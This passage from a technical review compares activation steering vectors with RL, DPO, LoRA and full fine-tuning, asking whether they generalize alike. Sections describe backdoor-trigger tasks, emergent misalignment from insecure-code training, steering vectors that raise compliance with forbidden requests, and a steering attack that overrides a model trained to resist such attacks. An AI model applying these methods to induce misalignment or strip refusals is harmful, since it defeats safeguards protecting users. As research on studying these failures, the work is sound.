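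These failures fit the hypothesis in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that RL mainly steers a model towards what it can already do. RL can only reward outputs that the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas supervised training can use examples that the model would almost never produce. The division is not sharp, though, because constant vectors still recover most of the DreamBooth gain, and in experiments by Adila and colleagues they came within a few points of supervised fine-tuning on standard tasks.

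### What would settle the question for preference training

DPO lies between these cases. Like RL, it makes some answers more likely at the expense of others and discourages the model from moving far from the original. But it learns directly from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward signal, and in data such as HH-Golden, another model wrote the preferred answers. The successes above might carry over to DPO when the pairs come from the model itself, but might fail to when they come from a much stronger one. The preference scores in the image experiments are encouraging because they are based on people's choices between images, but all eight of those models learned from a reward by RL. Cai and colleagues tested only tasks with answers that a program can check.

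The obvious experiment is to tune a language model with DPO on a broad collection like UltraFeedback, then fit a constant vector at every layer to match the tuned model's token probabilities. Researchers should also train a second set of vectors directly on the DPO loss, to see whether any shortfall comes from the vectors being constant or from how they were fitted. For comparison, they should train a LoRA with the same number of parameters. They should run the whole experiment twice, once with answers from the model itself and once with answers from a stronger one.

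A constant shift would be enough for most of what preference training adds on this kind of data if the vectors recovered at least 90% of DPO's gain on new prompts from the same collection, both in choosing the preferred answer and in the judged quality of free-form answers, and the LoRA did no better. If both sets of vectors fell well short and the LoRA did not, the missing part would have to depend on the input. The averaged vectors of Ferrao and colleagues achieved a third of the reduction in preference loss. That result is consistent with either outcome, because on text rendering an average recovered only about a fifth of a gain that a constant could supply almost in full.

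## Whether methods that match on the training task generalize alike

The constant vectors in the previous section matched RL mostly on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts. Replacing fine-tuning requires the last of the five senses of equivalence, the same behaviour on new tasks. If fine-tuning adds a constant shift towards a general concept such as caution, it should change behaviour far outside the training data, and so should a steering vector trained on the same data.

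Weight changes have more freedom. Suppose that coding prompts have h = (1, 1) at some layer, ordinary chat has h = (0, 1), and the training task calls for an extra output of 1 on coding prompts. At least three changes achieve this:

| Change | Extra output on coding | Extra output on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Constant of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight row (½, ½) | 1 | ½ |
| Weight row (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

All three changes have the same training loss, but the constant carries over to chat in full, the smallest weight change by half, and the last change not at all. Because their losses are equal, which one a method learns depends on which changes it allows and which of those training finds first.

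On closely related tasks, steering vectors sometimes generalize better than full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with both methods, and steering vectors did better on MATH-500, a set of harder problems. They attribute this to the regularizing effect of training so few parameters. But both data sets are mathematics, so a model that can solve one already has much of what it needs for the other.

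### Facts that the training data only imply

Out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts that its training data imply but never state, is a more demanding test. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied four such tasks with Gemma 3 12B.

| Task | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe choices | Always choose the risky option (or always the safe one), with no labels | Describe its own attitude to risk |
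| Backdoor | Choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger | Report that it has a backdoor |
| Locations | Give distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities | Name the city and answer questions about it |
| Functions | Predict the outputs of a function with a random six-letter name | Describe the function in words and in code |

They trained a rank-64 LoRA on the MLP output matrix of a single layer, so its activation shifts could have spanned up to 64 dimensions. To see how many they did span, they recorded the vector the LoRA added at each of the last 20 tokens of two passages, one from the training data and one about the battle of Trafalgar. For the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all pairs of these 40 vectors had a cosine with absolute value close to 1.

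Wang and colleagues conclude that LoRA "essentially adds a constant steering vector". But their cosines, like those in the DPO measurements by Raina and colleagues, show only that the shifts lie along one line, not that they are equal in size. Wang and colleagues also use absolute cosines, which ignore sign, so an adapter that pushed one token towards caution and the next away from it would pass their test.

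Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector is a better test. Vectors extracted from the LoRA shifts worked on the Functions task and matched LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalized less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks that had no backdoor.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen et al., 2025) repeats the comparison on two more tasks. In one, a model learns to write insecure code and then has to describe the code it writes. In the other, it learns to manipulate a user into saying a secret word ("ring" or "spring") and then has to reveal the word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly describe the trained behaviour. The extracted vector is the main direction of the LoRA shifts.

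| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The trained vectors match single-layer LoRA on every test and fall slightly short of all-layer LoRA on the secret words. Some of these tests are easy for a vector, though. One is the question "Do you write secure or insecure code?", which takes a one-word answer. A vector that only made words like "insecure" more likely would pass, even if the model had worked out nothing about itself. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the direction extracted from a model trained to be safe did favour words such as "cautious" and "lowering".

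The vectors are also specific to their tasks. Bozoukov and colleagues found that vectors for risky choices scored only 0.18 to 0.22 on the insecure-code questions, and vectors for insecure code scored about 0.1 on the questions about risk. Cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Each vector therefore seems to carry one particular fact or attitude, and training probably does not switch on a general direction for self-knowledge.

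Functions and Locations are harder to explain by a preference for a few words, since the model has to describe a function in code or answer questions about a city. But the trained vectors for these tasks acted only on the tokens of the codename. This is closer to giving a word a new meaning than to changing the model's general behaviour. It also requires someone to decide in advance where the vector should act, whereas with LoRA this has to be learned during training.

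Models trained with LoRA in every layer hardly ever showed out-of-context reasoning on Functions and Locations, although models trained with LoRA in a single well-chosen layer did. Wang and colleagues think the single-layer version avoids overfitting to the training set. If that is right, the larger adapter's extra freedom let the model fit the training examples without identifying the function or the city.

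Their general hypothesis is that the original model already represents the relevant concept, and that both methods find this representation and steer towards it. If so, a trained vector for a function should resemble the difference between activations on the function's real name and on its codename, but the cosine between the two was very low. Vectors trained from different random seeds also had low cosines with one another, so training isn't recovering one particular vector. The hypothesis could still be true, because Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors with low cosines can work through nearly the same circuit.

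Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector that reached nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the backdoor task, even though the task requires the model to behave differently depending on whether the trigger is present. They always added the vector at the last token before the answer, and they explain the result by its effect on that token's query. Suppose that this token gives the trigger 1% of its attention, and that the vector raises its score with the trigger by 3 and leaves its other scores alone. The trigger's share then rises to 17%, and the trigger's value vector can push the model towards risk. In a prompt without the trigger, nothing changes. Consistent with this explanation, restoring the original queries at that token in all layers made the trigger ineffective.

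However, the model could not report the backdoor with either LoRA or the vector, and both did worse on that test than the original model. The task therefore shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that the behaviour generalizes.

### Broad misalignment from an averaged vector

Emergent misalignment is a more worrying kind of broad generalization. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators. GPT-4o's answers were harmful about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

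Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. At its own layer, such an adapter can only add one direction with varying strength, so a steering vector might plausibly produce the same effect. Dunefsky and Cohan had earlier found that vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

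Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built vectors from models that were already fine-tuned. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding requests, without the answers, and took the difference in activations at each layer. They averaged the differences over the tokens of each prompt, then over prompts. They multiplied the result by 3 and added it to a few middle layers of the original model while it processed the prompt and generated its first three tokens.

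The table gives the share of coherent, harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 forbidden requests.

| Model | Training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Insecure code | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Insecure code | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Insecure code | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
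| Gemma 3 12B | Insecure code | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Secure code | 0.0% | 9.9% | 0.0% |

On all six models, steering with the insecure-code vectors produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did, and a second benchmark gave the same ordering. The steered models also brought up code unprompted less often. The average thus seems to keep the broad effect of the training but lose some of the narrow one.

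Small differences in the table mean little, because apparently identical settings for Qwen3.5-27B gave 23.3% in one experiment and 33.6% in another. The results also depend heavily on the multiplier. In a separate test that added the vectors to the first 16 layers, a multiplier of 1 gave 0.3% harmful answers, 2.5 gave 37.4%, and 5 gave none because the text became incoherent. At a multiplier of 1, each vector is as long as the mean shift that fine-tuning produced at that layer. The fine-tuned model gave 19.8% harmful answers, so its mean shift in those layers doesn't explain its behaviour, although the same direction produces many harmful answers when scaled up.

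The last row is harder to reconcile with the constant-shift view. Fine-tuning on secure code also made the model more willing to help with forbidden requests, but steering with the vector from that model did not, and the steered answers remained coherent. Ordinary code training seems to weaken refusal in a way that the averaged vector doesn't capture. The same effect may account for some of the 19.8% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

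These benchmarks also measure a different effect from the original, because they consist of explicit requests for harmful help. Betley and colleagues asked open-ended questions and distinguished their result from an ordinary loss of refusal. A vector could remove refusals without making the model more likely to praise dictators.

### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained to give bad medical advice could in principle learn only that. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) showed that this narrow solution exists, but finding it required a KL penalty that discourages changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced the general solution, which reached a lower loss and was more stable. On this account, the broad effect arises because a general change towards "give bad advice" fits the data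 efficiently.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds some support. The activation shifts that narrow fine-tuning caused on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with those on the evaluation prompts, as one would expect if much of the change is shared. The paper also reports runs with 29 learning schedules on one model and data set, none of which combined an equal or lower training loss with better behaviour on other subjects. Changing the schedule is evidently not enough to lead training to the narrow solution, at least in that setting.

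The general concept appears to exist before the bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after descriptions of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including code. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.51, compared with 1 for identical subspaces and 0.0008 for random ones. Adding the shared subspace's contribution to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

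That shows steering can reach the concept, but not that every fine-tuning run on bad data will. Nadaf calculated how the first optimizer step on insecure code would change the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers. It favoured misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code in an educational setting did, but measured by cosine, a step on harmless chat data favoured them even more. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the order predicted by comparing their first steps. For emergent misalignment, agreement between methods at the first step is therefore weak evidence that they generalize alike.

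### The same data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

The strongest evidence against a simple equivalence comes from Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure-code data for one epoch, either with rank-32 LoRA or by updating all the weights. Both methods used the same examples, prompt format, batch size and number of steps. Over four runs of each, 3.4% of answers to the original eight questions were misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, compared with 0.1% after LoRA training on secure code. After full fine-tuning, the figures were 0.3% for insecure code and 0.2% for secure code.

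In a further experiment, they varied the LoRA rank and also measured the mean activation shift and its cosine with a misalignment direction, which is the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They took these measurements on two probes. The first is the set of answers used to find this direction, and the second is the original model's answers to 20 other questions. Each figure comes from a single run.

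| Method | Misaligned answers | Final training loss | Cosine, first probe | Cosine, second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.20 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.13–0.14 | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.15 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 0.20–0.22 | −0.10 | −0.21 |

On the first probe, LoRA moves the model towards misalignment and full fine-tuning moves it away. On the second probe, all the signs are negative, so one can't conclude that the methods push in opposite directions. However, the methods rank in the same order on both probes, and that order matches their ranking by behaviour.

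Rank-1 LoRA and full fine-tuning ended with almost the same training loss, yet 83 of 800 answers were misaligned after rank-1 LoRA and only one of 800 after full fine-tuning. The gap probably isn't due to the training software, which also differed between the two methods. When Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 LoRA with the software used for full fine-tuning, 3.5% of answers were still misaligned. They also lowered the learning rate for full fine-tuning until its loss (0.159) matched LoRA's in that software (0.159 to 0.167), and only 0.75% of its answers were misaligned.

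These percentages overstate the difference. Full fine-tuning made the model answer most questions with code, even when they had nothing to do with programming. In the main run, 702 of 800 answers were code, which the misalignment rate effectively counts as harmless. In the run with matched loss, 6 of the 196 coherent prose answers were misaligned, or about 3%, compared with about 6% for rank-32 LoRA. So full fine-tuning did generalize far outside its training data, but it mostly spread the habit of writing code.

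That habit doesn't explain the whole gap. Drake and Eberstadt prompted the coding version of the same model to reason step by step, which raised the share of prose to about 90%, but misalignment after full fine-tuning stayed below 2%.

Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the existing misalignment direction, which happens to help. Full fine-tuning can build the separate mechanism and doesn't need that direction. As evidence, they steered the original model slightly towards misalignment and measured how quickly the loss on insecure code changed. The slope was −0.52, meaning that steering lowered the loss, compared with only −0.004 in the fully fine-tuned model.

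Part of this evidence is weak because the slope on secure code was −0.37, so most of the benefit has nothing to do with the code being insecure. The capacity argument also can't be about what a rank-1 update can represent, since the narrowest solution in the toy example at the start of this section had rank one. About 10% of the code that the models wrote was insecure at both rank 1 and rank 64. If capacity matters, it probably does so by affecting which solutions training reaches easily. Rank isn't the only influence, because the order reversed at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The rank-64 model gave 5.1% misaligned answers, while the rank-1 model, which had learned almost nothing, gave none.

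Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether full fine-tuning avoids misalignment because its updates are large. They added a penalty on the size of the weight change, and misalignment stayed at or below 1.1%. But the penalty also removed nearly all the insecure code, so the model had little left to generalize from.

The contrast between the methods depends on the data. After training on bad medical advice, LoRA produced 25.1% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 22.1%, compared with 1% or less after good medical advice. By this measure, the two methods generalize alike here. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that openly harmful advice is so close to general misalignment that training on it with any method produces general misalignment. The contrast on insecure code may also be specific to the model. The 7B and 14B versions showed little misalignment at any LoRA rank, and one of the five runs of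 rank-32 LoRA on the 32B model gave no more misaligned answers than its secure-code control. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on insecure code outside the Qwen2.5 family.

Steering doesn't reliably reproduce LoRA's effect in this model either. When Drake and Eberstadt added the misalignment direction from the LoRA-tuned model to the original instruction-tuned model, none of 800 answers was misaligned. Another vector of the same length, built by comparing the original model's answers under "evil" and ethical instructions, made 11.5% of answers misaligned. A direction that describes a tuned model's misalignment well evidently can fail to cause misalignment in the model it was tuned from.

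Models with equal training loss can therefore generalize differently, partly because of how their updates were constrained. In the out-of-context tasks, restricting LoRA to one layer led to the desired general solution. With insecure code, a low rank also led to a general solution, but a harmful one. A developer who switches from full fine-tuning to LoRA or steering because the methods score equally on the training task may get broader effects than before, wanted or not.

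### Directions in weight space

It would be too simple to conclude that fewer trainable numbers always mean broader generalization. One can also steer with weights, by fine-tuning a model twice towards opposite behaviours and subtracting one set of weights from the other. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, do this with DPO. They train one model on the usual preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then add a multiple of the difference to the starting model:

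θ_new = θ₀ + m(θ₊ − θ₋)

Swapping the labels exactly reverses the first DPO gradient, so after one step of plain gradient descent the subtraction only doubles the weight change. Later steps are no longer exact opposites. Both models may drift in some common way, for instance towards the style of the data set, and the subtraction removes that drift. A difference of means likewise removes what the two sets of activations have in common.

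Liang and colleagues drew two thirds of their mixed test prompts from collections other than the one that supplied their preference data. On Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o rated their method's answers 6.09 for helpfulness, against 5.94 for the best alternative, and 8.04 for harmlessness, against 8.60. The alternatives were other ways of training on preferences, so these scores don't show how weight directions compare with steering vectors.

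*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) compares how weight steering and activation steering generalize. Fierro and Roger built weight directions from pairs of small fine-tuning runs and used them to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and to induce misalignment. Weight steering often generalized further than activation steering, giving stronger control on new kinds of prompts before the model's general abilities suffered.

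Here the method with more parameters generalized more broadly, the reverse of the pattern with insecure code. How researchers find each direction may matter more than how many parameters it has. The weight direction comes from gradient training, whereas the usual steering vector is an average, and averages did much worse than trained vectors in several experiments above. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a vector on the same two data sets as the weight direction and test both on the same new tasks.

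## Whether the theory predicts when the cheap methods fail

Steering vectors and closed-form edits match training on some tasks and do badly on others. If the equivalence theory correctly explains why they match, it should also help predict which tasks they will do badly on.

Take a steering vector v with multiplier m, and let F be the part of the model after the intervention site. To first order,

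F(h + mv) ≈ F(h) + m J(h)v

where J(h) is the matrix of first derivatives of F at h. Suppose training would have shifted the same hidden state by Δ(h). The vector imitates training if m J(h)v is close to J(h)Δ(h) for every input and the omitted terms are small. This can go wrong in three ways:

1. The shift is too large. The omitted terms grow with the square of m, so at some point they outweigh the rest.
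2. The right shift differs between inputs, so no single v is close to all of them.
3. The estimated direction is wrong. A good constant exists, but the formula for v misses it.

Reducing the multiplier helps only when the shift is too large, and more data helps only when the direction is wrong because there were too few examples. If the right shift varies between inputs, neither will help, and the developer needs a change that depends on the input.

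### Preference and utility as the multiplier grows

A steered model can score highly for a trait while writing nonsense. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues use pairs of answers to the same prompt x, where A₊ shows the trait and A₋ doesn't. They write the model's probabilities for the two as

P(A₊|x) = U p

P(A₋|x) = U (1 − p)

Here p is the preference for the trait, and U, the utility, is the total probability of the two answers. Both go on a log-odds scale:

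preference log-odds = log(p/(1 − p)) = log P(A₊|x) − log P(A₋|x)

utility log-odds = log(U/(1 − U))

If steering changes the two probabilities from 3% and 1% to 0.9% and 0.1%, the preference log-odds rise from 1.1 to 2.2, but the utility log-odds fall from −3.2 to −4.6. The answer that shows the trait is now more likely relative to the other answer, but the model is less likely to give either one.

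Any two probabilities can be written this way, although Xu and colleagues present the split as an assumption that preference and utility are independent. A more practical concern is that U counts only two reference answers, so a steered model that writes a different but equally good answer also scores lower on utility.

As m grows, the preference log-odds first change in a nearly straight line, then bend, then flatten out. Utility is usually highest near m = 0 and falls in both directions before levelling off. Xu and colleagues explain both curves by supposing that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that later layers decode activations less reliably the further they are from it. They represent this reliability by a validity factor D(m) between 0 and 1. For positive m,

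D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊)^(−p₊)

where m₊ is the point at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L₊ sets how soon the decay starts and p₊ sets how fast it goes. Negative multipliers have three constants of their own. The two curves are then

preference log-odds = (αm + β) D(m) + b

utility log-odds = β_u D(m) + b_u

The slope α measures how much the shift points in the direction that represents the preference to later layers. The utility formula has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume the shift is nearly at right angles to whatever direction represents utility.

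For example, let m₊ = 0, L₊ = 100, p₊ = ½, α = 1 and β = b = 0:

| m | Validity D(m) | Preference log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.981 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 9.7 |

When m is close to zero, the results match what a first-order account would predict. Going from m = 1 to m = 2 doubles the preference and roughly quadruples the loss of validity, from 0.5% to 1.9%. Beyond m = 20, more steering adds almost no preference but still reduces validity.

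The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an average R² of at least 0.94 for every method on both models. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, so a good fit to a smooth curve isn't very surprising. Xu and colleagues also infer D(m) from the curves it is meant to explain, without measuring how far activations are from a manifold. The theory predicts that a large enough multiplier will do damage, but not how large it must be for a new vector.

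A harder test is to fit the constants on training data and use them to predict the curves on test data. The table gives the range of R² on AxBench across both models and all training objectives. A negative value means the prediction is worse than a flat line at the mean.

| Change | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA | −0.56 to 0.74 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
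| Local fine-tuning | −12.03 to −1.16 | −3.07 to 0.73 |

Each AxBench concept had only eight test examples, and predictions were mostly much better on the other two data sets. Still, the order makes sense, because a steering vector produces the same shift on every input, so its slope α should carry over to new inputs. With a weight change, the shift depends on h, so α does too.

### Whether the damage is specific to steering

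LoRA and local fine-tuning lose utility in much the same way when Xu and colleagues scale them up, so the damage comes from scaling rather than from steering itself. In practice it still affects steering more. Training finds a weight change that works at m = 1, and the loss would rise if the change became too large. No loss limits the length of a difference-of-means vector, which depends only on how far apart two sets of activations are, so the operator has to find a suitable multiplier by trial.

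The damage can also have causes other than leaving a manifold. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which one matrix maps h directly to the token scores, so steering has an exactly linear effect on the scores. They assume that each concept has its own set of tokens and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

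Let s(z) be the average log-probability of token z in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without it. Steering with the difference of means then gives

P(z|x, m) ∝ P(z|x) exp(m s(z))

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to m gives

s(z) − s̄(m)

where s̄(m) is the average of s over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its s(z) is above this average. But steering moves probability towards tokens with a high s, so the average keeps rising and eventually overtakes all but the highest. Every token except those with the highest or lowest s therefore has a single peak (possibly at a negative m), and very strong steering leaves only the few tokens at the top.

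Where the peak falls depends on the prompt. Suppose three tokens have s = 0, 1 and 2. If their original probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 on one prompt, the middle token peaks at m = 2.25. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on another, it peaks at m = 0.46, so a multiplier that suits the first prompt is far too strong for the second. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which a fixed multiplier steered some inputs too weakly and others too strongly. It tries to use hidden states to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed.

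Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. Their simplified model contains no manifold, yet strong steering still lowers the probability of normal answers in it, so the curves Xu and colleagues measured are compatible with either explanation.

### Activations that no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt could have produced. This seems to support the manifold explanation.

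There are only countably many prompts, so the activations they can produce have no volume in activation space. If a random vector shifts one of these points, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. A difference of means comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random and the proof needs a further step. For any two prompts, consider the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance isn't zero, so it can be zero only on such a set. They also show that a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

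The proof assumes randomly initialized weights trained for a finite number of gradient steps, an MLP with a real-analytic activation function such as GELU, and exact arithmetic. So it doesn't cover the rounding in real models, although an experiment with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

The theorem is only about exact equality. It applies equally to a multiplier of one in a billion, which would have no noticeable effect on the output, so it can't explain the loss of utility at large multipliers. It also doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a state very close to the steered one. The theorem is consistent with the result of Dherin and colleagues, who showed that every prompt has an equivalent weight change for each token, but not that every weight change has an equivalent prompt.

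Different internal states can produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues tested an attack that forces a model's answer to begin with "Here", and compared it with steering the model away from refusal on 572 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B complied with 3.8% of them normally, 92.8% after "Here" and 99.0% when steered. A version trained to resist internal attacks complied with none after "Here" but with 91% when steered. Success at steering is therefore poor evidence that a prompt will work, though the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that does.

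### When inputs need different shifts

How much the right shift varies is easier to estimate in advance. Let Δᵢ be the difference in activations for contrast pair i, let v be the mean of these differences, and define

R = (average length of the Δᵢ) / (length of v)

R equals 1 if all the differences point the same way, and grows as they cancel out. If they all have about the same length, their average cosine with v is 1/R, and the constant v accounts for a fraction 1/R² of their squared length.

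*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured this ratio in Llama 2 7B for 36 data sets of multiple-choice questions about personality and attitudes. It was about 2 for the data sets where steering worked best and above 4 for those where it worked worst. A constant explains at most about 25% of the squared difference in the first group and 6% in the second. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar relative amount in both groups, which suggests that steering worked worse in the second because the directions were more scattered.

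Sampling error can't explain the high ratios. The study used 500 pairs per data set for this measurement, and 500 random directions would give R ≈ √500, or about 22. Even the worst data sets have a real average direction, though it fits most individual pairs poorly.

On roughly a third of all test questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual data sets. A useless vector could easily reach 50%, for example if it only made "A" more likely and the desired answer was "B" half the time.

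Rewording the contrast pairs didn't help. Seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples, produced steering vectors whose cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors had similar average effects and tended to work well or badly on the same data sets. The difficulty seems to come from how the model represents the trait.

A second predictor is how well v separates the two sets of activations. Project each activation onto v, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the means of the projections for answers with and without the trait, and σ₊² and σ₋² their variances. The discriminability index is

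d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Data sets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six newer models and 38 data sets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the slope of the average score gap between the two answers as the multiplier increases. For every layer, they compared it with four statistics:

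- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations.
- Mean alignment is the average cosine between v and the individual differences.
- Manifold capacity measures how few random dimensions are enough to separate the two sets.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy.

The table gives the range of correlations with steerability across the six models.

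| Statistic | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor of steerability, but mean alignment predicts it about as well. SNR has the higher Pearson correlation in five of the six models, while mean alignment has the higher rank correlation in all six. Both still predict steerability after controlling for the layer or the data set, though controlling for the data set lowers the rank correlation to 0.56 for both.

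These are strong correlations for such simple statistics, and they support the theory's prediction about scattered differences. But part of the correlation for SNR may come from the length of v. Bhattarai and Alhanai don't rescale v to a standard length, and a longer v both raises SNR and produces a steeper slope for the same multiplier. They found that SNR generally predicts steerability better than the squared length of v alone, which suggests that length doesn't explain all of the correlation. The overall correlation of 0.76 still leaves about 42% of the variation in steerability unexplained, and every test used multiple-choice questions.

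### A change that depends on the context

If the right shift varies with the context, a weight change whose effect also varies with the context should do better. MetaSteer, by Jafari and colleagues, is designed for this. It uses DPO to train a change to all four attention matrices, and the changes to queries and keys have effects that depend on the context.

On AxBench, they compared it with prompting, the best method previously reported for that benchmark. The overall score again combines scores for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each out of 2.

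| Model | Overall: prompting | Overall: MetaSteer | Instruction: prompting | Instruction: MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

MetaSteer has the higher overall score on all six models, though its lead on Qwen3 4B is small. It follows the instruction less well on five of the six. On a test of personality traits, it is slightly behind the reference method on three models. In two economic games that test whether an emotion changes a model's decisions as it would a person's, it is ahead on five models but scores 16 out of 30 on Qwen3 1.7B, against 18 for the reference method.

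These results are only indirect evidence about context. MetaSteer also receives the concept in its input, so the comparison is between a prompted model and a prompted model with extra training on this kind of prompt. The extra training might explain the gain. A fairer test of the theory would train a set of constant vectors on the same preference data, or restrict MetaSteer to the value and output matrices.

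A more relevant comparison is between MetaSteer's average shift and a difference-of-means vector for each of 150 concepts. The two agreed most closely for changes that affect the whole answer, such as its language or format, and less closely for concepts such as how an argument develops. This roughly matches where one would expect a constant vector to work and to fail. But, as with the refusal vectors discussed earlier, a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out that some other constant vector would work.

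### When the estimated direction is wrong

A difference of means can miss a good direction because it comes from too few pairs. If the differences have similar lengths, the cosine between the mean of n pairs and the mean of unlimited data is about

1 / √(1 + (R² − 1)/n)

For R = 4, this cosine is 0.93 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports similar values on real data, above 0.9 and 0.95 for most data sets. These measured values are slightly inflated because the smaller samples were part of the 500 pairs used as the reference. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem with a few hundred pairs.

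Bhattarai and Alhanai studied this kind of error in artificial data, where the true direction is known. They built activations from many overlapping directions, only one of which differed on average between the two sets. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. But the other directions were equally common in both sets, so the only possible error came from the finite sample. Real contrast pairs can also differ systematically in ways that have nothing to do with the trait, and more data won't remove the error this causes. ProFS without centring is an extreme case, because the main direction it finds represents common words.

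Even a perfectly estimated mean may not be useful. The averaged vectors for text rendering in image models pointed the wrong way, even though fitted constants worked. Statistics that compare activations only with other activations can't detect this failure.

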